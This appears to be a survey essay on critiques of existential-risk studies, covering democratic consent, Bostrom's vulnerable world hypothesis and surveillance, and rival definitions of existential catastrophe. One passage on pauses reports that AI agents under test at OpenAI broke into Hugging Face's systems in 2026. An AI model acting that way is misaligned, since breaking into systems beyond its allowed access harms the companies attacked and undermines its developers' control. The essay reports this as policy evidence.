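Cremer and Kemp, who are sympathetic to this kind of research, conceded in 2021 that no coherent alternative to the techno-utopian approach yet existed. Two years later Beard thought one was forming, as researchers who still disagreed about methods and values came to see risk as emerging from whole systems. By then, Beard, Holt and colleagues had combined several of the new tools in a study of climate change. In 2024 the editors of a Cambridge anthology reprinted Liu and colleagues' paper and called its approach "now widely adopted". It was not universal, as RAND's list of six threats from the same year shows.

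Recent systems research has paid more attention to *amplification*, in which a society's own connections make a shock larger. In March 2021, a container ship ran aground in the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Researchers have also studied *latent* risk, which does no harm until conditions change. Termination shock is one example. Another is the shortage of easily extracted coal and oil that survivors of a collapse would face, which Bostrom listed among his crunches in 2002.

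The work on amplification suggests that making a society safer against small disasters may not make it safer against large ones. A country whose harvest fails can now buy grain from abroad, so trade has made local famines less deadly. But trade also encourages farmers everywhere to grow the same few high-yielding crops. If a disease destroyed one of those crops worldwide, every country would need to import grain in the same year, and few would have any to sell.

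## The democratic case: who decides, and the danger of the remedies

With a good enough model of the food system, a government could estimate how many lives each plan would save. But any plan to reduce existential risk also has costs and dangers, and somebody has to decide who will bear them. A ban on research with dangerous viruses might prevent a pandemic, but it might also delay a vaccine. Cremer and Kemp think a small group of scholars has been too ready to make such choices for all of humanity. Their objection is political, and it would apply even if Bostrom's arithmetic were correct.

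### The argument from representation

Cremer and Kemp's argument goes roughly as follows:

- Few people share the values behind the techno-utopian approach.
- Everyone would suffer from an existential catastrophe, or from a bad attempt to prevent one.
- The scholars who hold these values want to influence governments, and some of them already do.
- So a much wider public should help decide which risks to run and which remedies to accept.

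The democratic case depends on the claim that these scholars have influence, since nobody needs public consent just to share ideas. Cremer and Kemp point out that the UN Secretary-General referred to existential risks in a report setting out his vision, and that Boris Johnson cited Ord when he was prime minister. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, passes the field's advice to the British government.

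They accept that an unpopular moral view may be true. But its supporters would still need the consent of the people affected before acting on it, just as a surgeon with the right diagnosis needs the patient's permission to operate. Nobody can be as sure of a moral theory as a surgeon is of a broken leg.

Cremer and Kemp take democracy to mean more than elections. They follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who defines it as rule by a large and varied group of equals who discuss a question before they vote on it. They want citizens' assemblies to debate the field's recommendations, and ordinary citizens to approve them before governments act.

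They also expect such a group to reach better answers. They cite a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied team of problem-solvers beats a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. In the model, however, everyone on the team agrees about what counts as a better answer. The result is therefore a good reason to ask engineers and historians, as well as philosophers, how a power grid might fail, but it doesn't help decide whether extinction is far worse than a disaster with survivors, because people disagree about what "better" means in that case.

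### How people judge extinction

To show that utilitarian values are rare, Cremer and Kemp rely mainly on a figure from a 2009 survey in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers which kind of moral theory they accepted or leaned towards. Only 23.6 per cent chose consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, and total utilitarians are just part of that group. But deontology, which puts duties and rules first, got 25.9 per cent, and virtue ethics got 18.2. If scholars could use only moral theories that most philosophers accept, they would therefore have none.

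Philosophers are not a representative sample of humanity. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) turned Parfit's comparison of peace and two nuclear wars into an experiment with members of the public. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. (Parfit's figure was 99 per cent, but they wanted recovery to seem plausible.) Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or between 80 per cent dead and extinction.

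Parfit had predicted that most people would choose the first difference, and he was right. In the British sample, 213 of the 257 people who saw this plain version gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those 213 thought the step to extinction was the greater difference.

Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. Schubert and colleagues expected both changes to draw attention away from the suffering of the victims. A third version included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In the last, survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Americans.

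| Version | British people who thought the step to extinction was greater | Americans who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% |

The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes differently, but including them makes little difference. In the British sample, the figures would be 19 per cent for the plain version and 67 per cent for the utopian one. Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause. Of the 28 who saw the plain version and gave the expected ranking, 24 thought the step to extinction was greater.

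The reminder gives the Oxford school some support, because it doubled the share of people who agreed with Parfit even though nobody told them that the future would be good. Many of the others had probably not thought about later generations. The utopian version is weaker evidence, because people can regret the loss of a guaranteed paradise without believing that we are likely to get one. In another part of the research, 183 Americans expected, on average, that the future would be about as good as the present. The paradise also contained no posthumans, and nobody had to give anything up for it.

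In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. Preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. People gave it low priority even though they thought extinction possible. In another American sample, the median estimate of its probability over the next century was 5 per cent, but the median respondent said it would have to be 30 per cent before preventing it should come first. In China the two figures were 15 and 40 per cent.

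The researchers then gave some participants a ten-to-fifteen-minute lesson on expected value and told them to apply it. The lesson had no effect on how highly they ranked extinction. Bostrom's argument depends on multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss, and these participants still put healthcare first after learning to do this. They may have rejected the method or not seen how to apply it to extinction.

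Yet Americans also said that the world should spend far more on the problem. Their median answer was 11 per cent of global income, against the 2 per cent they thought it was spending. If spending reached 11 per cent, even Greaves and MacAskill would be unsure of strong longtermism. These were small online samples, and people easily name large percentages when they don't have to pay. Still, the public and the philosophers may disagree less about whether to spend more than about why. Cremer and Kemp are right that few people share the Oxford school's ranking of extinction above everything else, but concern about extinction is common.

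### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Consent matters most when the remedy is itself frightening. Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones have mixed effects, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn a black ball yet, but we cannot put back any ball we draw.

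According to *the vulnerable world hypothesis by bostrom*, a forum post that copies out Bostrom's definitions, the hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for the present state of the world, in which states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve its worst problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade, according to *civilizational vulnerabilities*, another post about Bostrom's paper.

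Nuclear bombs are hard to make because they need rare materials. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, there would be 8,000 bombers among eight billion people. Police who stopped 999 out of every thousand would still miss eight, and eight cities would be destroyed. Punishment afterwards would be useless, so the police would have to prevent nearly every attempt.

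Bostrom calls this kind of vulnerability "easy nukes". He also considers weapons that would let a state destroy its rivals without fear of retaliation, small harms by many people that add up to a disaster, and experiments that go wrong in ways nobody foresaw. Better policing would do little to stop a state that wanted to strike first, so he thinks general protection would need both better policing and effective global governance.

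To show what thorough policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a surveillance system with deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. When software detects suspicious behaviour, it alerts a "freedom officer", who can send a drone or the police.

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives us *a* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but he leaves open whether they would be desirable on balance. He says little about their dangers because he thinks readers already know them.

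Cremer and Kemp think these qualifications count for little. Bostrom published the paper in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted the idea in a TED talk and a magazine article. In the box he wrote that a general defence against inventions of this kind would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which in some cases would have to be in place before anyone had made the invention. An aspiring autocrat could quote that sentence without the rest of the paper. Cremer and Kemp go too far when they call surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's "preferred solution", but they have good reason to complain that he described the benefits of such a system at length and left readers to work out the dangers themselves.

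We can make their objection using only the Oxford school's own premises. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance this century of an invention that would permanently ruin civilisation unless the police could watch everyone, and that the tags would remove this risk. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that a ruler would take over the system and use it to make his power permanent. On Bostrom's definition such a tyranny is an existential catastrophe, so the tags would raise existential risk by about two percentage points. With other figures they would lower it, and nobody knows the right figures. We would have to live with the surveillance from the start, even if nobody ever made the invention.

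### Emergencies and security

A surveillance system that ends in tyranny is an example of *response risk*, the risk created by measures taken against another risk. Cremer and Kemp think the techno-utopian approach is especially prone to it, because almost any measure can look reasonable compared with losing an astronomically valuable future. They compare its supporters to Marx, who never meant communism to excuse a dictatorship, and don't accuse them of wanting to justify atrocities.

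Cremer and Kemp's best historical evidence concerns nuclear weapons, which could destroy civilisation. The United States gave the president sole power to launch its missiles, because a Soviet attack might have left only minutes to respond. It also developed a system of military secrecy that voters could hardly supervise. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the country became less democratic and not necessarily safer. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more of their emergency powers, after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This correlation may not be causal, since governments that use more emergency powers may be worse at handling disasters for other reasons.

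In *Existential security* (2023), Hobson and Corry explain how this can happen without anyone intending it. They draw on the theory of *securitisation*, according to which voters will accept exceptional measures they would normally reject if leaders persuade them that the survival of something they value is under threat. In 2020, the political scientist Nathan Sears proposed that governments apply this way of thinking to humanity as a whole.

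Hobson and Corry doubt that governments can safely treat existential risks like security threats. An army at the border is a threat, and the emergency can end when the army leaves. But there is always a risk that somebody will one day invent a bomb that is easy to make. If governments treat such risks as threats, exceptional measures may become permanent and spread to anything that might conceivably contribute to a disaster. Humanity also has no government, so somebody has to speak in its name, and Hobson and Corry expect that to be a "global security elite" from countries that are already powerful. They give no example of a government taking emergency powers because of existential risk studies, so this is a warning about how harm could occur.

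Bostrom has also defended pre-emptive force. In 2002 he imagined a country that insisted on developing self-replicating robots able to destroy the biosphere, and wrote that other states must treat the decision to go ahead as an act of aggression. Many people would agree with him if the robots were that dangerous, but some government would have to make that judgment, and governments have gone to war over weapons that did not exist.

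### Genocide and the place of politics

Bostrom classes genocide as a *local* terminal risk on his scale of risks because it destroys a people but not humanity. In *Endgame Philosophy*, Schuster and Woods call this classification callous and mistaken. They argue that people who commit genocide are trying to permanently change what it is to be human by removing some ways of being human from the Earth. They quote Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the concentration camps were laboratories for changing human nature.

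This argument works only for some genocides. A genocidal regime that could rule the whole world forever would meet Bostrom's own definition of an existential risk. If others defeat the regime, as the Allies defeated the Nazis, its results are not worldwide, even though its aims were. Bostrom can therefore say that he was classifying disasters by scale, without meaning to belittle the victims. But where his category decides who gets research money, a problem outside it may lose support even if nobody meant to belittle it.

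Schuster and Woods also argue that we can't make humanity safe once and for all, because people will always disagree and will always be able to hurt one another. They therefore see a plan to end the danger permanently as a plan to end politics, and they trace the origin of genocide to plans of that sort. Like Arendt, they would rather build lasting public institutions in which people can go on disagreeing. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a later chapter of the same book, they call for new forms of democracy and admit that these might include "a kind of planetary government". Bostrom also thinks we may need global governance. Schuster and Woods would presumably give citizens more say in it, but they don't explain how.

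### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, who wrote the history of the field with Beard, make a more hostile case in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism (an optimistic, largely Californian form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform everything), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space), rationalism (an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven share members and ideas, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do almost any intellectual task. They would prefer engineers to build systems that have a definite purpose and that others can test.

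We can check the claims about ideas by reading. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among the crunches in his 2002 paper, meaning the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until the species could no longer sustain an advanced society. This is an old eugenic worry, though he thought other developments would make it irrelevant long before it mattered. So transhumanism has the ancestry that Gebru and Torres describe, but that doesn't show that its present claims are false. Huxley also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and that is no reason to reject conservation. The ancestry also doesn't extend equally to all seven movements, since someone can join Giving What We Can to pay for bednets without having any opinion about posthumans.

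Gebru and Torres's claims about motives need a different kind of evidence. To show that these beliefs drive the race, they would have to show that the people running AI companies would have acted differently without them. Some of those people have talked about transforming humanity, but they also stand to become very rich, and a grand vision can help them raise money. Others with similar beliefs want to slow AI down because they fear it will kill everyone, so the beliefs alone can't explain which side someone takes.

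### Whether anyone can stop a dangerous technology

If most of the danger comes from new technology, an obvious remedy is to stop developing the dangerous parts of it. Cremer and Kemp complain that the Oxford school seldom considers this seriously. Bostrom thinks all the important basic technologies will eventually arrive unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, so he would rather change the order in which they arrive, an approach called differential technological development. Other writers argue that military and economic competition forces states to build anything that would give them a large advantage.

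Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could know, decades ahead, which of two technologies that don't yet exist will be more dangerous. They also ask why it should be easier to adjust the speeds of many connected technologies around the world than to ban one of them. They notice that researchers on existential risk are often willing to stop dangerous work in biology but not in AI, and suspect this is because AI, unlike experiments on viruses, is central to the techno-utopian vision. Another possible explanation is that more companies expect to make large profits from AI than from making viruses more infectious.

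Cremer and Kemp's precedent for a successful ban is the 1976 convention on environmental modification (ENMOD). During the Vietnam War, the United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt its enemy's supply routes. The treaty prohibited the hostile use of such techniques, and they say it seems to have curtailed further research. It shows that states can agree to give up a type of weapon. But weather modification had not proved very useful in war, and the treaty leaves countries free to use it peacefully, so they gave up little by signing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a harder test of whether states will give up a weapon, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme.

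The two policies, a moratorium and differential development, are also closer than the quarrel suggests, because pausing a dangerous technology while others work on a defence is itself differential development. Bostrom ranks safety so far above speed that he should welcome a fifty-year moratorium if it made us even slightly safer. He objects in principle only to a permanent halt.

Ord similarly objects that natural risks would eventually destroy us if we gave up all further technological progress. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody has shown we couldn't protect ourselves with the technology we have. The dispute is partly about timescales. Cremer and Kemp give Ord's best guess for natural extinction risk as at most 0.05 per cent a century. At that rate, we would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of dying out within a thousand years, but less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving a million. So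 Ord is right about the very long run. But he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, mostly from human causes, and the natural risk during a pause lasting centuries is tiny by comparison.

Events in 2026 gave some evidence about whether anyone could enforce a long pause. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its rival Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some of its riskier training. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination within the industry and between countries, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Later that month,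 OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after further incidents.

The American government refused to join in. The Associated Press reported the president's vow in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On the same day, 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. The United States and China have agreed to talks about AI, with the next exchange due by November.

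These pauses show that a company can stop work it considers dangerous, at least for a few weeks, which a strict believer in technological inevitability would not have predicted. But they are not evidence that rivals could keep to a ban for decades. In February Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

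The episode is also a problem for anyone who expects democracy to bring caution. The company executives asked for restraint, and the elected president rejected it. Cremer and Kemp could fairly answer that a presidential election is very different from a citizens' assembly on AI, and that neither the president nor the companies had consulted the public.

### Limits on harm, and people who cannot vote

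Ord and MacAskill both deny that concern for the future justifies any means. In *The Precipice*, Ord warns readers against acting without integrity or on their own authority, partly because one such person could discredit the whole cause. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says that calculations that seem to justify harming people for a better outcome are almost never correct in practice. The argument he and Greaves make for a duty to the far future also allows for absolute prohibitions. Cremer and Kemp imagine a techno-utopian sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of a vast future. Someone who simply maximised expected value might do that, but Ord and MacAskill give reasons not to.

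A government that uses their arguments need not share their restraint, which is what Cremer and Kemp fear most. But a government can abuse any serious concern, including public health and climate change, and we don't usually stop studying a danger for that reason. We can at least expect someone who proposes an intrusive remedy to say how it might go wrong and how people could get rid of it.

That few people hold a view is also a poor reason to keep it out of politics. In 1700 a worldwide survey would probably have found very little support for abolishing slavery. Cremer and Kemp's argument is compatible with this, because they want minorities to persuade the public before acting on its behalf. The early abolitionists did have to persuade people, but enslaved people, who most needed abolition, had no vote.

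Requiring public approval can also favour one side. If a treaty to restrict a technology needs the consent of a citizens' assembly, but a company can develop the technology without asking anyone, the rule slows down only the people who want to be careful. Cremer and Kemp's reasoning also applies to the company, which is imposing a risk on everyone too, so to be consistent they should demand public consent for developing the technology as well as for restricting it.

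Future generations are the hardest case because they may have more at stake than anyone alive, but they can't attend an assembly. An electorate could democratically choose to enjoy a dangerous technology for fifty years and leave the consequences to people not yet born. Some governments have tried to allow for this. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. But a commissioner has to decide what future people would want without being able to ask them. If she assumes that they will resemble us, she will probably protect the climate and the health service. A transhumanist in the same job might think this approach failed posthumans.

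## Whether existential risk can be defined without a theory of value

To define existential risk, Bostrom and Ord have to decide what it would mean for humanity to lose its future. Cremer and Kemp think both of them favour technological futures, Bostrom openly and Ord less obviously, because his wording is more abstract. We can test this complaint by applying the definitions to particular cases.

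### Four futures and four definitions

Suppose that humanity's future takes one of these courses:

- A nuclear war kills everyone.
- People live for a billion years in a just, sustainable society that never develops advanced technology.
- A worldwide tyranny lasts for a thousand years and then falls, and humanity recovers.
- Artificial minds replace human beings, and flourish.

Bostrom's 2013 definition covers premature extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, and Ord later defined it as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. An extinction-only definition covers just the end of our descendants' existence.

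| Is it an existential catastrophe? | Bostrom | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Ord | Extinction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war kills everyone | Yes | Yes, if the future looked good on balance | Yes | Yes |
| A billion years without advanced technology | Yes | Open: depends on your values | Open: depends on what "potential" means | Not while it lasts |
| A tyranny that falls after a thousand years | No | Yes, if escape looked unlikely | No, in hindsight | No |
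| Flourishing artificial minds replace us | No | Open: depends on your values | No, if they are moral agents | Open: depends on who our descendants are |

The war seems the easiest case, but under the expected-value definition, someone who thinks the future will contain far more suffering than happiness would not count it as a loss. Greaves mentions people who think humanity's early extinction would be good on balance because of what we do to other animals. Bostrom's definition explicitly includes premature extinction, so the war counts however bad the future would have been.

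The billion-year society is Cremer and Kemp's own example. Bostrom would classify it as permanent stagnation, and they object that this makes it morally equivalent to a nuclear war that kills everyone. The objection goes too far, because two events can belong to the same class without being equally bad. But anyone who follows maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, will try to avoid both without asking which is worse.

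Under the expected-value definition, the verdict on this society depends on the values of the person judging it, even when people agree on every fact and probability. Suppose there was a 10 per cent chance that humanity would settle the galaxy, until everyone irrevocably gave up advanced technology. A total utilitarian might value the settled galaxy at a million times as much as the simple society. If the simple society is worth 1, the decision reduced expected value from about 100,000 to 1, a loss of 99.999 per cent. Someone who cares more about justice than numbers might rate the society at 90 out of 100 and humanity's earlier prospects at 50, so for her the decision nearly doubled expected value.

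The definition also requires an *event*. A permanent ban on advanced technology is an event, but people might also never invent the technology, without any event stopping them. Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that we think more naturally about events than about things that fail to happen.

Ord's definition leaves the case open for another reason. He counts futures that depend on new inventions as part of our potential, so permanently losing all of them seems to destroy much of it. But he also explains the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and a just and contented society is not among the bad futures he describes, which have no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation in some terrible form with little or no value.

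This society would not count as extinct while it lasted, but its people would die when the Earth became too hot. Greaves says that a definition based on extinction must include the word "premature", since humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. This extinction is premature if the word means "sooner than physically necessary", because people with spaceships could have lasted much longer, but not if it means "before the planet became uninhabitable". So even the extinction-only definition needs a standard for how long humanity should have lasted.

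The tyranny isn't an existential catastrophe for Bostrom, because the loss turned out not to be permanent, though nobody living under it could have known that. It isn't one for Ord either, because his category is an *unrecoverable* dystopia. Under the expected-value definition, the answer depends on how likely escape looked when the regime took power. The takeover was an existential catastrophe if the chance was 1 per cent, but not if regimes of this kind usually fall.

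Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include artificial minds, so their replacing us need not be a catastrophe on his account. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as explaining that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Happy machines that couldn't respond to moral reasons might therefore not count as humanity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" for whatever we care about, so replacement by such machines would be an almost total loss to someone who cares about human beings in particular, but no loss to someone who cares about well-being wherever it occurs. Cremer and Kemp would rather study the risk to *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask living humans what they want.

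None of the four definitions depends on how the replacement happens. If the machines killed eight billion people and then flourished, that would be the greatest crime in history but not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

### Naming the threats before defining the potential

Cremer and Kemp think it is circular of Ord to put safety first and leave the *long reflection* on our best future until afterwards. They argue that we can't know we are safe unless we know which events would destroy our potential, and that we can't know this until we have used the long reflection to work out what our potential is.

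Put like that, the objection is too strong. Parents can have their daughter vaccinated and teach her to read without knowing what she will want to do with her life. Cremer and Kemp anticipate this reply, and grant that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter and that an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options. So perhaps Ord only needs humanity to keep its options open, which would require agreement on just a few clearly bad outcomes.

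The reply works for extinction, but it is less convincing for the permanent collapse of civilisation. Cremer and Kemp say that Ord never explains why a world without farming, cities or writing would have less potential. Ord gives part of an answer in an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, where he describes a catastrophe that ruins the environment as well as civilisation, so that people can never recover. They could not take up farming if they wanted to, or deflect an asteroid, so they would have fewer options than we do, whatever they valued.

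But we want to keep the good options, not as many options as possible, because nobody wants to preserve the option of a worldwide tyranny. People who value equality or freedom far above comfort might think the foragers had lost very few good options.

The reply fails altogether when two good options exclude each other. A professional ballet dancer usually has to start training as a child, so parents who wait until their daughter is eighteen to let her decide have usually ruled out that career. Some people hope that humans will redesign their own biology, and others want a world in which nobody has done so. A permanent ban on such changes would end the first hope, and the arrival of much more powerful posthumans might end the second. A temporary ban keeps both options open for later generations, but people alive today who hoped to live for centuries will die while it lasts.

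Humanity would face choices like this on the way to safety, before any long reflection began. Cremer and Kemp point out that even COVID-19, a much smaller crisis, led people to disagree about what a good society is. Ord can begin by preventing extinction and a few other outcomes that nearly everyone would hate. But this isn't enough for what he calls existential security, which requires a low risk of *every* existential catastrophe, including those that people disagree about.

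### Hidden values and vague thresholds

Cremer and Kemp say one advantage of Bostrom's approach is that his values are easy to see. A reader who doesn't care about technological maturity knows what to reject. When an author writes only of "potential" or "value", the moral assumptions come in later, through the examples. Cremer and Kemp observe, for example, that the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells admiringly on settling space and enhancing humanity.

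Ord could fairly say that these are his own hopes and that readers may substitute theirs. But they can't easily do this with his estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is one in six, because it covers extinction, collapse and dystopia together. Someone who rejects part of Ord's idea of a bad future can't tell how much to subtract.

Cremer and Kemp say that the media repeatedly report Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk as the chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had advised writers to say "extinction risk" when they meant that, and *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* repeats the advice.

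Cremer and Kemp also ask how severe the destruction of potential must be before it counts as "drastic", and how much expected value is "a large fraction". Greaves thinks the threshold should be vague because the concept is vague. She suggests 90 per cent but would find 50 per cent reasonable.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 3 per cent chance of extinction this century and a separate 4 per cent chance of a dictatorship that would destroy 60 per cent of the future's expected value. If the threshold for an existential catastrophe is a loss of 50 per cent of that value, she would report an existential risk of 7 per cent. If the threshold is 90 per cent, the same beliefs would lead her to report 3 per cent. So Cremer and Kemp are right that nobody can reproduce an estimate of existential risk without knowing the threshold.

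The threshold matters much less when she has to decide what to do. Wherever she sets it, her expected loss is 3% × 100% + 4% × 60% = 5.4 per cent of the value at stake. She can compare policies by how much they reduce that figure, without calling any outcome "existential". The threshold would affect her choice only if she followed a rule like maxipok, under which the dictatorship either counts fully or doesn't count at all.

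### The faults that better wording can repair

Greaves points out in her survey of possible definitions that if we judge events by their actual results, even helping someone across the road could turn out to be an existential catastrophe. Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami were part of that disaster, would avoid this problem. However, it would also exclude extinction, the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, because most of what longtermists regret about extinction would come afterwards. Greaves thinks it more natural to judge events by their expected value.

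Greaves then considers two meanings of "potential" that Ord discusses. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible. By this definition, a tyranny that humanity had a 1 per cent chance of escaping would destroy no potential, because the best future would remain possible. She adds that even after extinction, a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity. The second meaning is the expected value of the future if humanity acted as well as it could. But a lasting tyranny worries us because we don't expect people to act as well as they could. She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, and that it would be less confusing to say so.

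Expected value depends on probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked for objective ones without saying where to find them. If the laws of physics are deterministic, whatever happens always had a probability of 1, and no event changes the expected value of anything. We could instead use the chances that appear in ordinary descriptions of the world, as John F. Kennedy did when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But we would then have to choose which kind of description to use, since a psychologist and an economist might give different chances for the same event.

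Greaves prefers the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, but these also raise a puzzle. Suppose a tyranny secretly has technology that makes revolt impossible, while its subjects' evidence supports a 40 per cent chance that a revolt would succeed. If a free future is worth 100 and the tyranny is worth nothing, the expected value on their evidence is 40. When they find out about the technology, the expected value falls to zero. The discovery therefore looks like an existential catastrophe, even though it changes only what people know.

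She solves this by considering only what an event would *cause*, not what it would reveal. The discovery didn't make the tyranny permanent, so it isn't a catastrophe. Philosophers use the same distinction to argue that you shouldn't choose an action merely because it would be good news. A smaller remaining difficulty is that people who have known about a takeover for thirteen years have already allowed for it in their probabilities, so they must judge the takeover by the evidence available before it happened.

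Greaves finally recommends defining an existential catastrophe as the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity. She considers a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all. They have no descendants, and by 2200 life is back to normal. If there were enough victims, this could reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves includes "permanent" to exclude such cases, because they are unrealistic and she wants to concentrate on the real dangers. That is sensible, but if "permanent" means that the loss must actually last forever, we can no longer say whether a tyranny with a small chance of escape is a catastrophe. It has to mean that, on the evidence we have, the loss would affect the whole of the future.

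These repairs make the definition much clearer about time and probability, but we still have to say how good each future would be. Greaves measures the "large fraction" by comparison with immediate, painless extinction. She acknowledges that this works only if extinction would be enormously bad, and that anyone who disagrees needs a different standard.

We could define existential risk without evaluative words by describing the events we believe to be worst. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both seen possible advantages in a purely descriptive definition, partly because some scientists are uncomfortable with talk of value. Bostrom's "technological maturity" is descriptive in this way, since an engineer could in principle tell whether a civilisation had reached it. But he chose it because he thought most of the future's value depended on it, and admirers of the billion-year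 society would have chosen something else.

### Why extinction would be bad

Cremer and Kemp expect much more agreement about extinction than about potential. They are probably right, but philosophers who think extinction would be bad disagree about why, and their reasons affect what we should do about it.

According to Cremer and Kemp, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. On these grounds, a war that killed everyone would be only slightly worse than one that killed 99 per cent. These reasons would not apply if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody was distressed by it.

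Johann Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake and that we should respond to this value by trying to keep humanity in existence. Similarly, we might want a language with few speakers to survive without thinking that a thousand times as many speakers would make it a thousand times as valuable. Cremer and Kemp describe a view of this sort, and say it gives us a reason to want humanity to survive for a long time, but not to want as many future lives as possible.

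Both Finneron-Burns and Frick can regard the nuclear war as a terrible disaster, and neither has any reason to call the billion-year society a catastrophe. Frick would consider it a great success. The two philosophers would disagree about whether a government should choose food reserves for a billion people or a refuge for ten thousand. Finneron-Burns's reasons favour the food, while Frick's give the refuge special importance because humanity might not survive without it. The artificial minds are a harder case for Frick, who would have to decide whether they continued humanity or merely succeeded it.

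### Separating the ethics from the risk analysis

Cremer and Kemp proposed in 2021 that researchers divide the field into four subjects. *Extinction ethics* would cover how good or bad human extinction would be. *Existential ethics* would compare different forms of society to provide grounds for deciding which losses are existential. The other two, *catastrophic risks* and *extinction risks*, would cover the causes and probabilities of global catastrophes and of extinction. In the 2024 version of their paper, they added that existential ethics should also consider how to organise societies in the present.

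A volcanologist could then estimate the chance that an eruption would kill everyone without any opinion about posthumans or the value of unborn people. A total utilitarian and a follower of Finneron-Burns could both use her estimate. A separate figure for extinction would be an improvement on a single number that combines extinction with several kinds of disappointing future.

The division works less well for disasters that leave survivors. Researchers can check whether a disaster has killed a tenth of humanity, but choosing to count deaths rather than lost freedoms or languages is a moral judgement. Even the study of extinction risks depends on a moral judgement if artificial minds might replace us, because researchers have to decide whether that would count as extinction.

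Values also affect how much evidence a researcher demands. Dismissing a real danger may lead to deaths, while warning of one that doesn't exist may lead governments to waste money or restrict useful research. How sure she should be before issuing a warning depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and ask researchers to state their assumptions and separate the subjects where they can.

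A permanent tyranny that killed few people would fall outside both proposed risk subjects. Cremer and Kemp would discuss it under existential ethics, beginning with dystopias that most moral theories reject. But philosophers can't tell us how likely such a regime is, and political scientists might neglect the question if it were classed as ethics.

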